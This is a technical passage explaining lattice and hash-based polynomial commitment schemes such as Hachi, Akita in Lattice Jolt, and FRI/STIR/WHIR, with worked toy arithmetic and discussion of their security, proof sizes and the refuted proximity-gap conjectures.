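The alternative is to draw the random numbers from an extension field, a larger field built out of the small one. Its elements are short lists of numbers modulo q, much as a complex number is a pair of real numbers. For example, take all expressions a + b·u modulo 101, with the rule u² = 2. The product of 2 + u and 3 + 4u is 6 + 11u + 4u², which simplifies to 14 + 11u. This field has 101² = 10,201 elements, so a random choice from it is much harder to guess than one from the original 101.

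The rule u² = 2 gives a field only if 2 has no square root modulo the chosen prime. Modulo 101 it has none, so every nonzero element has an inverse. Modulo 97, 14² is 2, so (u − 14)(u + 14) is zero although neither factor is, and the result is not a field.

If each element of the extension field is a list of four numbers modulo a 32-bit q, the field has about 2^128 elements. The cheater's chance of passing the same sum-check falls from 50/2^32 to 50/2^128, or about 2^−122. The committed data can remain 32-bit numbers.

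### Ring switching

The toy sum-check dealt with an equation between numbers, but Hachi has to check equations between ring elements. Nguyen and colleagues convert them with a technique called ring switching, which Huang, Mao and Zhang introduced in 2025 to prove R1CS statements over polynomial rings.

To see how it works, group the toy numbers in pairs to form a ring of degree 2. The matrix becomes (12 + 45X, 71 + 30X) and the secret vector becomes (1, 1 + X). Multiplied as ordinary polynomials, without the rule X² = −1, they give

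```
(12 + 45X)·1 + (71 + 30X)·(1 + X) = 83 + 146X + 30X²
```

The ring's rule turns 30X² into −30, so the commitment is 53 + 146X, or 53 + 49X modulo 97. Applying the rule amounts to subtracting a multiple of X² + 1, here 30·(X² + 1). The prover can therefore restate the ring equation as one between ordinary polynomials modulo 97:

```
(12 + 45X)·1 + (71 + 30X)·(1 + X) = 53 + 49X + 30·(X² + 1)
```

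The prover commits to the quotient, 30, along with the secret vector. The verifier picks a random value for X, say 10, only after this commitment. The left side is 74 × 1 + 80 × 11 = 954 and the right side is 58 + 30 × 4 = 178, and both are 81 modulo 97.

The substitution turns each ring element into a single field element, leaving ordinary dot products that sum-check can handle. At d = 64, both sides of the equation have degree at most 126, so a false equation holds at no more than 126 points. In an extension field of 2^128 elements, the chance of randomly picking one of those points is about 2^−121.

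Each equation needs only one quotient, however many products it contains. Greyhound's system of 34 equations would need 34 quotients, a small addition to a secret vector of hundreds of thousands of polynomials. The verifier saves much more work than this adds. A direct ring multiplication takes 4,096 multiplications of small numbers. Evaluating a public polynomial at a point of the extension field takes about 256 once the powers of that point are known, and each later product takes 16 if done directly. Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that their verifier performs no ring multiplications.

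Testing at a random point also helps proofs that use no lattice commitment. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data, and its ciphertexts are usually made of elements of the same kind of ring. *Northstar* (Yeoh, Eloul and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier hash-based system that proved every step of the NTT and took nearly half an hour to prove one bootstrapping, the operation that refreshes a ciphertext. The *Northstar* system is also hash-based, but it lets the prover supply a polynomial in both its ordinary and transformed forms, then compares the two at a random point.

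### Returning from the field to the ring

Sum-check ends with a claim about a polynomial's value at a point in the extension field, but the commitment contains ring elements. Greyhound takes its answer from one constant coefficient, which holds a single number modulo q, too little to represent an extension-field element. Hachi therefore includes a separate reduction, which works because a suitable ring contains a copy of the extension field.

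In the ring of degree 4 modulo 101, where X⁴ = −1, let u = X − X³. Then u² = X² − 2X⁴ + X⁶ = 2, so the ring elements a + b·u behave exactly like the elements of the field in the earlier example.

Take the polynomial f(x) = 3 + 2x, whose values at 0 and 1 are 3 and 5. At x = 2 + u, its value is 7 + 2u. This value is also the weighted sum 3·(1 − x) + 5·x, a dot product between committed values and public weights. The reduction packs each side into one ring element:

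```
values:   3 + 5X²
weights:  (1 − x) + x·X² = −1 + 2X² + 2X³
```

Replacing X with 1/X in the weights and multiplying the two gives 7 − 6X − 11X² − 10X³. Replacing X with 1/X in this product gives 7 + 10X + 11X² + 6X³. The two products add up to 14 + 4X − 4X³, or 14 + 4u, which is twice the claimed value of 7 + 2u.

The trace of an element is the sum of its versions under a group of such substitutions. *Trace Pairing* (Julius Zhang, 2026) derives the general identity behind Hachi's method. If each element of the extension field is a list of k numbers, the trace equals d/k times the dot product. For d = 64 and k = 4, one ring element holds sixteen field elements, and the trace has sixteen terms. For k = 1, the trace is d times the constant coefficient, so the method used in LaBRADOR and Greyhound is a special case. Zhang also extends the identity to other families of rings.

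Nguyen and colleagues say that existing lattice commitments can add the reduction as a module without adopting the rest of Hachi. Akita, which a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* presents as Hachi's successor, is part of a complete proof system.

### Speed, size and the remaining square root

In the full scheme, the trace reduction first turns the evaluation claim into a ring equation. Greyhound's matrix technique then reduces this equation to linear equations about a much smaller secret vector. Ring switching moves the linear equations into the field, and sum-check reduces them to a claim about one value of the polynomial that represents the vector. This is another evaluation claim, but about a polynomial of size roughly √N.

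The prover must still show that the vector is short, and sum-check can help with this too. A number x is −1, 0 or 1 exactly when (x + 1)·x·(x − 1) is zero, so a sum-check can test all the entries at once, with random weights to stop errors from cancelling.

Nguyen and colleagues measured a 12.5-fold speed-up in verification for Hachi over Greyhound, with proofs of about 55 KB, only about 2 KB larger than Greyhound's. Nguyen helped design both schemes, so a badly configured baseline is less likely here than in Greyhound's own comparison with older systems.

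Hachi helps the prover less than the verifier because, as in Greyhound, the prover has to split every coefficient into digits and commit to all of them, which takes time proportional to N. The quotients and sum-checks are extra work, but they involve the smaller vector, so they should add little for large polynomials.

For a polynomial in ℓ variables, with N = 2^ℓ coefficients, Hachi's verification time grows roughly with √(Nλ), where λ is the security level, typically 128 bits. This improves on Greyhound by a factor of about λ, ignoring logarithms. In both schemes, verification time grows with the square root of N, so a polynomial with a million times as many coefficients takes about a thousand times as long to check. A 12.5-fold speed-up therefore lets the verifier check a polynomial with about 156 times as many coefficients in the same time.

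The toy sum-check shows where the square root comes from. The verifier had to compute A(2, 5), and because the entries of A are random, it had to read them all. In Greyhound's largest published setting, the matrix A has 18 rows of 101,000 polynomials, or about 116 million numbers. Ring switching makes each number less work to process but does not reduce how many there are.

### Attempts to avoid the square root

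HyperWolf, a May 2025 preprint that also relies on Module-SIS, arranges the coefficients in a k-dimensional array and removes one dimension per round, which makes the verifier's work proportional to k·N^(1/k). Two dimensions give the same square-root scaling as Greyhound, and log N dimensions give logarithmic scaling. At N = 2^25, HyperWolf reports proofs 8 times smaller than those of Cini and colleagues and over 200 times smaller than SLAP's. It describes its proofs as similar in size to Greyhound's, with much faster verification. However, interpolating between the sizes that Cini and colleagues published puts HyperWolf's proofs at roughly 150 to 200 KB, about three times the size of Greyhound's.

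A more serious problem is that the commitment, as Ban and Lee describe it, cannot be binding, however hard Module-SIS is. It uses copies of one small matrix side by side to keep the public parameters small, so swapping two blocks of data never changes the commitment. With the matrix (12, 45, 12, 45), for example, the vectors (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 0) both have the commitment 69. The error may be in the scheme or only in the survey's description of it.

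Zhang and colleagues withdrew the preprint in October 2025 and replaced it with a revised scheme the same month. *Serval* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) added an implementation and a proof that the extracted vector meets the same norm bound as the honest prover's. At 2^20 coefficients, Serval's proofs are 8 times smaller than those of Fenzi and colleagues and 85 times smaller than SLAP's. Applying either ratio to the sizes that Cini and colleagues list for those two schemes gives a Serval proof of about 430 KB. Serval therefore seems to need proofs several times the size of Greyhound's or Hachi's to provide its stronger guarantee.

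Another way to avoid the square root is to give the public matrix a structure that the verifier can exploit. If a row consists of the powers 1, v, v² and v³, its multilinear polynomial is a product of two short factors:

```
(1 − x1 + x1·v²) · (1 − x2 + x2·v)
```

A row with a billion entries would need only thirty factors. In *Grand Danois*, Kallesoe and Khoshakhlagh (2026) modify Hachi to use a matrix with this kind of structure. Their verification time grows with ℓ, the number of variables, instead of √N, and they estimate proofs of 80–90 KB at 2^32 coefficients. In exchange, they replace Module-SIS with vanishing SIS, the assumption that short solutions remain hard to find even though the matrix's structure gives an attacker an additional pattern to exploit.

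*RoKoko* (Klooss, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Nguyen also co-wrote, gets faster verification in exchange for longer proofs. It reports verification 100 times faster than Greyhound's, with a similar proving time and proofs of roughly 200 KB. Its verification time is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows with a power of log N.

| Scheme | Growth of verification time | Speed-up over Greyhound | Proof size |
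|---|---|---|---|
| Greyhound | √N | 1 | 53 KB at 2^30 |
| Hachi | √N | 12.5 | about 55 KB |
| Grand Danois | log N | – | 80–90 KB at 2^32 (estimate) |
| RoKoko | polylogarithmic | 100 | about 200 KB |

If the two speed-ups are comparable, RoKoko verifies about eight times faster than Hachi, but its proofs are nearly four times as long. An auditor who receives a few proofs about very large computations would probably prefer RoKoko, since another 145 KB is trivial to send. Hachi's shorter proofs make it more attractive for a blockchain that stores every proof permanently.

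## Akita and Lattice Jolt: a lattice commitment in a working proof system

Hachi is only a commitment scheme, so another system has to turn a program into the polynomials that Hachi commits to. Jolt, an open-source proof system from a16z crypto (the crypto arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz), does this for ordinary programs. It used to depend on Dory, an elliptic-curve commitment. In September 2026 a16z crypto released Lattice Jolt, which replaces Dory with Akita, a lattice commitment that has a transparent setup and relies on Module-SIS. The blockchain company LayerZero led Akita's development with Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Southern California and a16z crypto.

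### From a program to a trace

Jolt is a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which proves that a simulated processor ran a program correctly. The name doesn't quite fit Lattice Jolt, which has no zero knowledge yet, and a16z crypto's *The key ingredient for builders* suggests "succinct" virtual machine instead. The simulated processor uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that standard compilers support, so a developer can write a training step as ordinary code without working out its equations by hand.

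The toy training step with w = 3, x = 2 and y = 5 takes four instructions:

| Cycle | Instruction | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiply | 3, 2 | 6 |
| 2 | subtract | 6, 5 | 1 |
| 3 | multiply | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 4 | subtract | 3, 2 | 1 |

This record is the trace, and each executed instruction counts as one cycle. The prover has to show that every result is correct, that every input is the value the program last stored at the location it was read from, and that the instructions ran in the right order.

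Jolt proves results by looking them up in tables. For example, the table for AND on two bits is (0, 0, 0, 1), for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. To look up 1 AND 1, the prover commits to a vector with a one in the fourth position and zeros elsewhere. The dot product of this vector and the table is the result, and sum-check can prove all the dot products of a long trace together.

A table for two 64-bit inputs would have 2^128 entries, too many for any computer to store. The system's original paper, *Jolt*, avoids storing such tables by using their regular structure. AND on 64-bit numbers, for instance, multiplies matching bits and adds the products with weights 1, 2, 4 and so on. The verifier can therefore evaluate the table's polynomial at a random point without reading the table.

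The prover cannot write down a vector of 2^128 entries, but it can split the position into pieces. With eight bits per piece, a 128-bit position becomes sixteen vectors of 256 entries, each containing a single 1. Every lookup adds 4,096 entries to the committed data, but only sixteen of them are nonzero.

### Why zeros are cheap to commit to

An Ajtai commitment to such data takes little computation, because the prover skips the zeros and does one addition for each 1. With the toy matrix A = (12, 45, 71, 30), for example, the commitment to (0, 0, 1, 0) is 71, the third column of A.

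Packing numbers into polynomials preserves this advantage. In a ring of degree 2, a pair of entries with a single 1 becomes either 1 or X, and multiplying a0 + a1·X by X gives −a1 + a0·X. This only swaps the two coefficients and changes one sign, so the prover still doesn't have to multiply any numbers. The entries are also short from the start, so the prover doesn't have to split them into digits as Greyhound's prover does.

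Elliptic-curve commitments to sparse data also take little computation, and Jolt's design took advantage of this from the start. According to a16z crypto, this shared property let the developers replace Dory with Akita and leave the rest of Jolt intact.

Most hash-based commitments gain much less from zeros because the prover first extends the data with an error-correcting code. Suppose the prover draws a cubic polynomial through the values 0, 0, 1, 0 at positions 1 to 4 and extends it to positions 5 to 8. The new values are −6, −20, −45 and −84, and the prover has to compute and hash all of them. In its announcement of Akita, LayerZero (2026) lists much better performance on sparse data as one advantage of lattices over hashes.

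### What Akita inherits from Hachi

Jolt relies on sum-check, so it needs support for multilinear polynomials and extension fields, which Hachi provides and Greyhound does not. Akita and Hachi are also both connected to the University of Southern California, where Jiapeng Zhang, one of Hachi's designers, works.

Jolt commits to many polynomials and merges their openings, which creates a problem for a lattice commitment that would not arise if the prover opened one polynomial at a time. a16z crypto's documentation page *Dory* describes the additive property of Dory's commitments as critical for this merging step. With Dory, the weights used to merge the openings can be any numbers.

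Openings of a lattice commitment have to be short. Multiplying the toy vector s = (1, 0, 1, 1) by 40, for example, gives (40, 0, 40, 40), which is far too long. A lattice scheme therefore needs another way to merge openings, such as the short challenges in LaBRADOR.

LayerZero puts Akita's proofs at 65–80 KB, larger than Hachi's 55 KB, although the two figures may not describe the same workload. LayerZero also says that Akita's memory use, excluding storage of the polynomial itself, grows more slowly than the polynomial's size. Lattice Jolt targets 128 bits of security, but LayerZero's announcement does not list the ring degree, module rank or modulus behind that target. LayerZero released a technical paper and the source code along with Akita.

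The announcement also argues that replacing the commitment makes all of Jolt secure against quantum computers, because the remaining parts are secure no matter what computer an attacker has. This argument leaves out Fiat–Shamir and the need for an extractor that works on a quantum prover.

### Why the new prover is faster

In the original design, committing to data was the largest part of the prover's work, at about six 256-bit field elements per cycle. According to a16z crypto, the prover now spends most of its time multiplying field elements, and the switch to lattices shortened those elements from 256 to 128 bits.

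Elliptic curves need the longer numbers because the best known attack by an ordinary computer takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, so 128-bit security requires about 2^256 points. Jolt's field had to be about the same size because the committed values multiply those points.

A lattice commitment gets its security from the size of the Module-SIS problem. The field only has to be large enough that a false claim is unlikely to pass a check at a random point. In Lattice Jolt, the probability of this grows with the logarithm of the number of cycles. For a billion cycles the logarithm is about 30, so the probability is about 30/2^128, or 2^−123. The developers say standard techniques can recover the five bits by which this falls short of 128.

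A laptop processor multiplies 64-bit numbers. A 256-bit element takes up four of these, so multiplying two elements takes sixteen small multiplications if the processor multiplies every part of one by every part of the other. A 128-bit element takes up two, so the same method takes four. If multiplication made up about two-thirds of the old proving time, making it four times faster would double the overall speed, which is roughly what the developers report.

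### Speed, memory and proof size

a16z crypto ran its tests on a MacBook and gives the number of RISC-V cycles that the prover handled per second:

| Version of Jolt | Processor only | With the graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve (Dory) | over 1 million | about 4 million |
| Lattice (Akita) | over 2 million | over 10 million |

The release therefore made Jolt about ten times faster on the same laptop, but most of the gain came from using the graphics chip. Replacing the commitment made the prover two to two and a half times faster. The graphics-chip comparison is probably cleaner. The developers also rewrote Jolt from scratch in the six months before the release, which made graphics-chip versions much easier to build.

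According to a16z crypto, proving a computation four years earlier took millions of times as long as running it. The firm now puts the factor at roughly 10,000, so a one-second computation would take almost three hours to prove. If the prover handles 2 million cycles per second, this factor implies that the program runs at 20 billion instructions per second without proving, about the most that one fast laptop core can achieve. If the prover keeps ten cores busy, proving takes closer to 100,000 times as much total computing as running the program.

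Memory is likely to limit Lattice Jolt before proving time does. It needs about 200 bytes per cycle, down from 300, though LayerZero describes the saving as about twofold. A billion cycles therefore need 200 GB. A laptop with 64 GB could hold about 320 million cycles, which its graphics chip would prove in half a minute. LayerZero suggests that Akita's low memory use lets Jolt prove enormous programs without recursive composition, in which one proof certifies others. But total memory still grows in proportion to the number of cycles, so a long training run would need either a machine with a vast amount of memory or a prover that works in segments and links them.

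According to a16z crypto, Lattice Jolt's full proofs are under 100 KB, while those of other post-quantum zkVMs range from 200 KB to more than 600 KB. That comparison predates Magnetar, a quantum-resistant system from Microsoft that also supports standard programming languages. *Magnetar brings faster, simpler, quantum-ready zero-knowledge proofs* (Potts, 2026) announced the system in October.

For a regulator, verification time may matter more than another hundred kilobytes. The developers say the prover and verifier both became two to three times faster, but they give no time in seconds. Dory's verification time grows with the logarithm of the data size, while Hachi's grows with the square root. If Akita's also grows with the square root, its advantage over Dory will shrink and eventually disappear as computations get longer.

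All these measurements come from organizations with a stake in the result. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in LayerZero. The release post omits which MacBook the developers used. The Quantum Insider's *a16z Crypto Rebuilds Jolt Proof System With Post-Quantum Security And Faster Performance* covers the same release. Outside comparisons of lattice and hash-based proofs, such as the one from 2025 that Rameshan and Messmer (2026) cite, cover signature aggregation with LaBRADOR, so they are of little use for estimating how fast Akita can prove an arbitrary program.

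### Deployment on the Zero blockchain

LayerZero developed Akita for its blockchain, Zero. On most blockchains, every validator reruns every transaction. Chowdhary (2026), in *LayerZero Adds Hash-Based Proving to Jolt Pro*, explains that Zero's block producers run the transactions and prove that they followed the network's rules, using Jolt Pro, LayerZero's in-house prover built on Jolt. Validators only check the proofs. Similarly, an AI developer would prove its claims about a training run and a regulator would check the proofs, although a training run is a far larger computation.

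LayerZero scheduled Zero's public launch for November 30, 2026. Basis Desk's *Tether Deploys USD₮ on LayerZero's Zero Blockchain* (2026) reports that Tether issued its digital dollar there on the first day. Real money on the network gives attackers a strong incentive to try to forge proofs, so a long period without theft would be useful evidence that the software is secure. It would be weaker evidence for the lattice assumption, because nobody yet has a quantum computer that could be used to attack it.

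The launch alone doesn't show that Zero's blocks carry Akita proofs. Jolt still has an elliptic-curve version, and when LayerZero called Akita "production-ready" in September, it was describing the software, not reporting its use. In the same announcement, LayerZero called Akita a first significant step towards making Zero quantum-secure and said that more work remained.

### Audits and formal verification

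A proof system can fail even if its mathematics is sound, as the flawed ports of LaBRADOR showed. In a 2024 hacking contest set by zkSecurity, players used a deliberately altered copy of the Jolt library to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the verifier accepted the proof. A programmer could introduce a similar weakness by accident.

An outside auditor who publishes as n0zom1z0 examined Jolt's code from April 2026 and reported severe findings. The auditor checked whether the proved execution matches execution on a real RISC-V processor, whether the proof properly constrains the values the prover supplies, and whether the verifier's answer depends only on the proof and the public statement. If the answer also depended on the state of the verifying program, a regulator and a court could reach different verdicts on the same proof.

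Division shows why values supplied by the prover need careful checks. Division is awkward to prove directly, so the prover can supply a quotient and a remainder, which the system checks with a multiplication and an addition. For 17 divided by 5, the correct quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2, because 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. But a quotient of 2 and a remainder of 7 also pass, because 2 × 5 + 7 = 17. The system must also check that the remainder is smaller than 5, because without that check a cheater could prove a false result.

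The audit predates Lattice Jolt. The developers have since rewritten the code, which may have removed some of the flaws, but the new code needs its own audit.

Parts of Jolt are formally verified, meaning that a computer has checked a proof that the code or its equations do what they should. Chowdhary reports that in September 2026 LayerZero finished verifying the step that expands RISC-V instructions into simpler ones, for 60 of 67 instructions.

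Other researchers checked how Jolt expresses instructions as polynomials. For single bits, for example, XOR corresponds to x + y − 2xy, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four possible inputs. Formulas for longer numbers are harder to check because a processor works on bits while the proof works in a finite field. *Automating Bitvector and Finite Field Equivalence Proofs in Lean* (2026) presents BitModEq, a tool for proving that the bit and field versions always agree. It verified all 24 encodings from Jolt's original lookup method and 12 of 15 from a newer one. The best configuration of cvc5, an existing automatic solver, verified 21 and 5 respectively.

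These results make it less likely that Jolt proves the wrong statement about an instruction. They don't cover Akita's code or its choice of lattice parameters, where an error could let a cheater forge a proof even if the program is encoded correctly.

### Zero knowledge and standards

An AI developer that wants to hide its data and weights cannot use Lattice Jolt yet, although the elliptic-curve version of Jolt already has a private mode. In September, a16z crypto promised a companion paper on zero knowledge "shortly". The private version was still forthcoming on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic quantum attack leaves Jolt security estimate unchanged* (2026). That piece reports on an article by Justin Thaler, who has led Jolt's development.

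Thaler says that in both versions, the data behind a saved proof will stay private even if someone breaks the underlying mathematical problem decades later. A developer could therefore use the elliptic-curve version today without exposing its weights to a future quantum computer. The remaining risk is that such a computer could forge proofs. Once one exists, an old-looking proof will convince nobody without independent evidence that it predates the computer, such as a copy in a regulator's archive.

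Privacy is also a problem for folding schemes, which merge many pieces of a computation before proving them and could help with long training runs. Dall'Ava (2026), in *LatticeBlindFold*, points out that essentially every folding scheme since Nova, the first, leaks information about the witnesses it merges, including the lattice schemes LatticeFold and SuperNeo. Dall'Ava adapts Nova's method of hiding the data for use in SuperNeo, but describes the result as a first step.

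NIST has standardized the lattice schemes ML-DSA for digital signatures and ML-KEM for establishing shared keys, and a16z crypto stresses that Lattice Jolt relies on the same family of assumptions. Standardization gives many cryptographers a reason to study those assumptions. But NIST's review did not examine Akita, which has its own parameters and a much more complicated security argument than a signature scheme.

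Work on standards for general proof systems is at an earlier stage. *Longfellow ZK* (2026), a July draft in the format used by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, specifies a system built on sum-check and a hash-based commitment. It even gives the exact polynomial that defines its field of 2^128 elements. Independent programmers would need an equally detailed specification of Akita to write compatible verifiers for it. The Longfellow draft is only a proposal, and the IETF has not necessarily endorsed it.

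### A second, hash-based backend

On November 29, 2026, LayerZero announced a version of Jolt Pro with a hash-based commitment. Chowdhary reports that LayerZero wants Zero to rest on more than one cryptographic assumption, so that a flaw in one commitment would not automatically compromise the other. The announcement came a day before Anthropic published its quantum algorithm for lattice problems, and a16z crypto had said in September that it would build a hash-based Jolt, so the decision was not a public response to that algorithm.

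Keeping two backends helps only with flaws they don't share. Both use Jolt's translation of instructions into polynomials, so a mistake there could make both accept a false claim. Switching to the second backend after an attack protects only future proofs. An auditor who wants more protection could demand both proofs for the same computation from the start, and a cheater would then have to break both commitments. The extra storage would be negligible for a few large computations, but the prover would have to do most of the work twice.

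LayerZero also expects application developers on Zero to choose between the backends. It predicts that the hash-based version will prove at least as fast as the one with Akita, but with larger proofs. EconoTimes reports that Thaler similarly expects both versions to reach 5–10 million cycles per second on a laptop CPU, with proofs under 100 KB for lattices and several hundred kilobytes for hashes. If these predictions hold, Akita's lasting advantage over hashes will be proof size, not speed, and an auditor with only a few proofs to store would gain little from that.

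The hash-based version works in binary fields, which suit hashing and can represent a zero or a one very compactly. This should reduce lattices' advantage on sparse data. However, arithmetic in a binary field has no carrying. The number 3, or 11 in binary, becomes X + 1, and its square is X² + 1, or 101 in binary, which represents 5 instead of 9. Proving an ordinary multiplication therefore takes extra work. a16z crypto expects the hash-based version to use memory less efficiently and to need a lot of computation for programs with many multiplications.

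Thaler describes the hash-based Jolt as nearly complete. LayerZero has released an open-source prototype of its own backend but has not announced a deployment date or named the hash function. It is interested in transactions, where hashing makes up much of the computation. Training a neural network consists mainly of multiplications, so the hash-based version's speed on a blockchain may be a poor guide to its speed on a training step.

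## The hash-based alternative: size, speed and disproved conjectures

Nearly every post-quantum succinct argument in production is hash-based, according to a16z crypto. These systems need no lattice assumption, but to keep proofs small, many of them depend on conjectures about polynomials as well as on a hash function. Mathematicians disproved the strongest of these conjectures in November 2025.

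### How FRI tests for low degree

The Merkle root in a hash-based commitment fixes a list of values but doesn't show that they come from a low-degree polynomial. FRI, a 2018 protocol, provides evidence that they do by folding the polynomial until only a constant is left.

Take f(X) = 1 + X² + X³ modulo 97. It has four coefficients, and the prover evaluates it at eight points:

```
x       1   −1   22  −22   33  −33   47  −47
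f(x)    3    1   75   22   70   73   12   43
```

The prover commits to these values, and the verifier replies with a random number r, say 5. The prover separates the even powers from the odd ones, f(X) = (1 + X²) + X·(X²), writes Y for X², and merges the two parts into (1 + Y) + 5·Y = 1 + 6Y. The squares of the eight points are only four different numbers, so the next list is half as long:

```
y        1   −1   22  −22
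f1(y)    7   92   36   63
```

The prover commits to this list too. The prover then uses a second random number, say 3, to fold 1 + 6Y into 1 + 3·6 = 19, and sends the result openly.

The verifier now picks a random position, say 33, and asks for f(33) = 70 and f(−33) = 73. Modulo 97, the even part is half their sum, which is 23, and the odd part is their difference divided by 2·33, which is 22. The folded value at 33² = 22 should therefore be 23 + 5·22 = 133, which reduces to 36 and matches the second list. The verifier then asks for f1(−22) = 63 and repeats the calculation with 36 and 63, which gives 19.

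The same test can prove an evaluation. To show that f(2) = 13, the prover runs the test on (f(X) − 13)/(X − 2), which is X² + 3X + 6. If the claimed value were false, the division would leave a remainder, and the resulting list would not come from a low-degree polynomial.

### Why the number of queries sets the proof size

Suppose the prover changes f(33) to 71 and leaves everything else alone. The verifier notices only if it queries ±33, one of four pairs. In general, if a list differs from every low-degree polynomial in at least a fraction δ of its positions, each query exposes the prover with probability about δ, so all s queries miss with probability about (1 − δ)^s.

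Each query adds to the proof's size because the prover must send a Merkle path for every layer. For a polynomial with 2^20 coefficients and 2^21 values, a typical design folds sixteen values into one at each step, rather than two into one, which leaves five layers. The paths have 17, 13, 9, 5 and 1 hashes, totalling 1,440 bytes, and the opened values, at 16 bytes each, add 1,280 bytes. At 2.7 KB per query, 128 queries need about 350 KB, close to the 388 KB that Nguyen's talk lists for FRI at this size.

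How many queries the verifier needs depends on how large a δ the designer can justify. It also depends on the rate ρ, the number of coefficients divided by the number of values. At rate 1/2, there are three natural choices:

| Choice of δ | Formula | Value at rate 1/2 | Queries for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique decoding | (1 − ρ)/2 | 0.25 | 309 |
| Johnson radius | 1 − √ρ | 0.29 | 256 |
| Capacity | 1 − ρ | 0.5 | 128 |

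At most one low-degree polynomial lies within the unique-decoding radius of the list. More than one may lie within the Johnson radius, but mathematicians have long known that there are only a few. Proofs of FRI's security covered distances up to the Johnson radius, so designers who wanted the 128 queries in the last row had to assume that FRI was also secure beyond it.

A lower rate makes each query more effective but gives the prover more values to compute and hash. Many systems also use grinding, which makes the prover solve a small hash puzzle before learning the queries. A puzzle that takes 2^16 attempts adds 16 bits of security, because a cheater must solve it again for every retry.

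### What STIR and WHIR save

FRI shrinks the polynomial and its list of values by the same factor, so the rate stays at 1/2 and every layer needs the same number of queries. STIR, by Arnon, Chiesa, Fenzi and Yogev, shrinks the list more slowly than the polynomial. If each round divides the number of coefficients by sixteen but only halves the number of values, the rate falls from 1/2 to 1/16, then 1/128, and so on. At the Johnson radius, the five layers then need 256, 64, 37, 26 and 20 queries, while FRI needs 256 for each.

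STIR's later paths are longer than FRI's because its trees stay larger, but there are far fewer paths. For the polynomial above, paths and opened values total about 310 KB, compared with 700 KB for FRI with 256 queries. This rough count omits STIR's additional checks and the savings in both protocols from overlapping paths.

WHIR, by the same four researchers, combines the falling rate with the sum-check protocol, so it can directly test claims about polynomials in many variables. Its main advantage over STIR is faster verification.

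### The proximity-gap conjectures

Each FRI fold adds two lists, the even part u and r times the odd part v. A cheater whose lists are both far from any low-degree polynomial hopes that their sum is close to one. For example, neither u = (1, 2, 3, 4) nor v = (4, 3, 2, 1) is close to a constant list, but for r = 1 their sum is (5, 5, 5, 5). For every other r modulo 97, the four entries of u + r·v are all different, so only one of the 97 values of r helps the cheater.

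A proximity-gap theorem limits the number of lucky values of r. If u + r·v is close to a low-degree polynomial for more than a few values of r, then u and v must both be close to low-degree polynomials. Researchers had proved this up to the Johnson radius and conjectured that it held up to capacity.

Mohnblatt's *Proximity Gaps* (2025) counts six papers on the subject that appeared within one week, three of which disproved the conjecture. One of them, Crites and Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (2025), refuted three versions, including the one WHIR's designers had used. Another is *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (2025) by Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, some of whom had proposed the original conjecture. It also improved the proven security bounds for FRI, as LambdaClass' *A sharper look at FRI* explains.

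The counterexamples rule out only a region near capacity. Kambiré later proved in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields* (2026) that for some polynomial codes the gap fails at a distance of order 1/log n below capacity, where n is the number of values. Such a failure removes the reason for believing that a system with those settings has the advertised security, though it doesn't produce a forged proof.

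Mohnblatt estimates that repairing a system by moving its settings just outside the refuted region, where security is still conjectured, would increase proof size and verification time by 2–3 percent. Moving to proven settings would double both, in line with the step from 128 to 256 queries in the table. Proving time would hardly change in either case, because the prover spends most of it computing and hashing the values. A regulator who receives a few proofs about very large computations could therefore insist on proven settings with little added work.

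### What mathematicians have proved since

Proofs for modified codes came early. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) showed that the gap extends almost to capacity if the evaluation points are random. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026) covers codes that bundle several values into one symbol. Neither result applied to the structured sets of points that FRI uses.

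The Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports development of the Ethereum blockchain, offered a Proximity Prize for settling the question. In September 2026, *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proved that over prime fields, for any fixed distance below capacity, the number of nearby polynomials grows only as a power of n. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) extended the method to proximity gaps almost immediately. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) reports that AI helped with both results, and gives a simplified proof that also covers extension fields built from a large enough prime.

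These theorems are consistent with the counterexamples, because the refuted region gets narrower as n grows. But they don't yet let designers go back to fewer queries. Jeronimo's bound on the number of lucky values of r is n^C, where C depends on the distance from capacity. Even if C were only 6, the bound would allow a list of 2^21 values to have 2^126 lucky values of r, a quarter of a field with 2^128 elements. Jeronimo doesn't claim practical constants and leaves the largest safe δ open.

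The outlook is worse for binary fields, which are built from the prime 2. *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes* (Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami, 2026) shows that at rate 1/4, the number of nearby polynomials can grow faster than any power of n just beyond the Johnson radius. The codes in the paper use every element of the field as an evaluation point, whereas proof systems normally use a small subset, so the result isn't an attack on any of them. But it gives designers working in binary fields a strong reason to stay within the Johnson radius.

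### What happened to deployed systems

Under the original conjecture, a system at rate 1/2 with 84 queries and 16 bits of grinding had 100 bits of security, because each query added one bit. At the Johnson radius, each query adds half a bit, and the total falls to 58. The theorems guarantee the lower figure, but the best actual attack may be much harder.

Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, gave a milder warning about zkVMs that prove Ethereum blocks, writing that "what was advertised as 100 bits might actually be 80". The Ethereum Foundation, where Kadianakis works, wants validators to check these proofs instead of rerunning every transaction, so anyone who could forge one could create money from nothing.

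The Ethereum Foundation (2025) had already asked for 128 bits of security, or 100 at first, and proofs under 300 KiB. In December 2025 it began to require provable security and set deadlines:

| Deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB |

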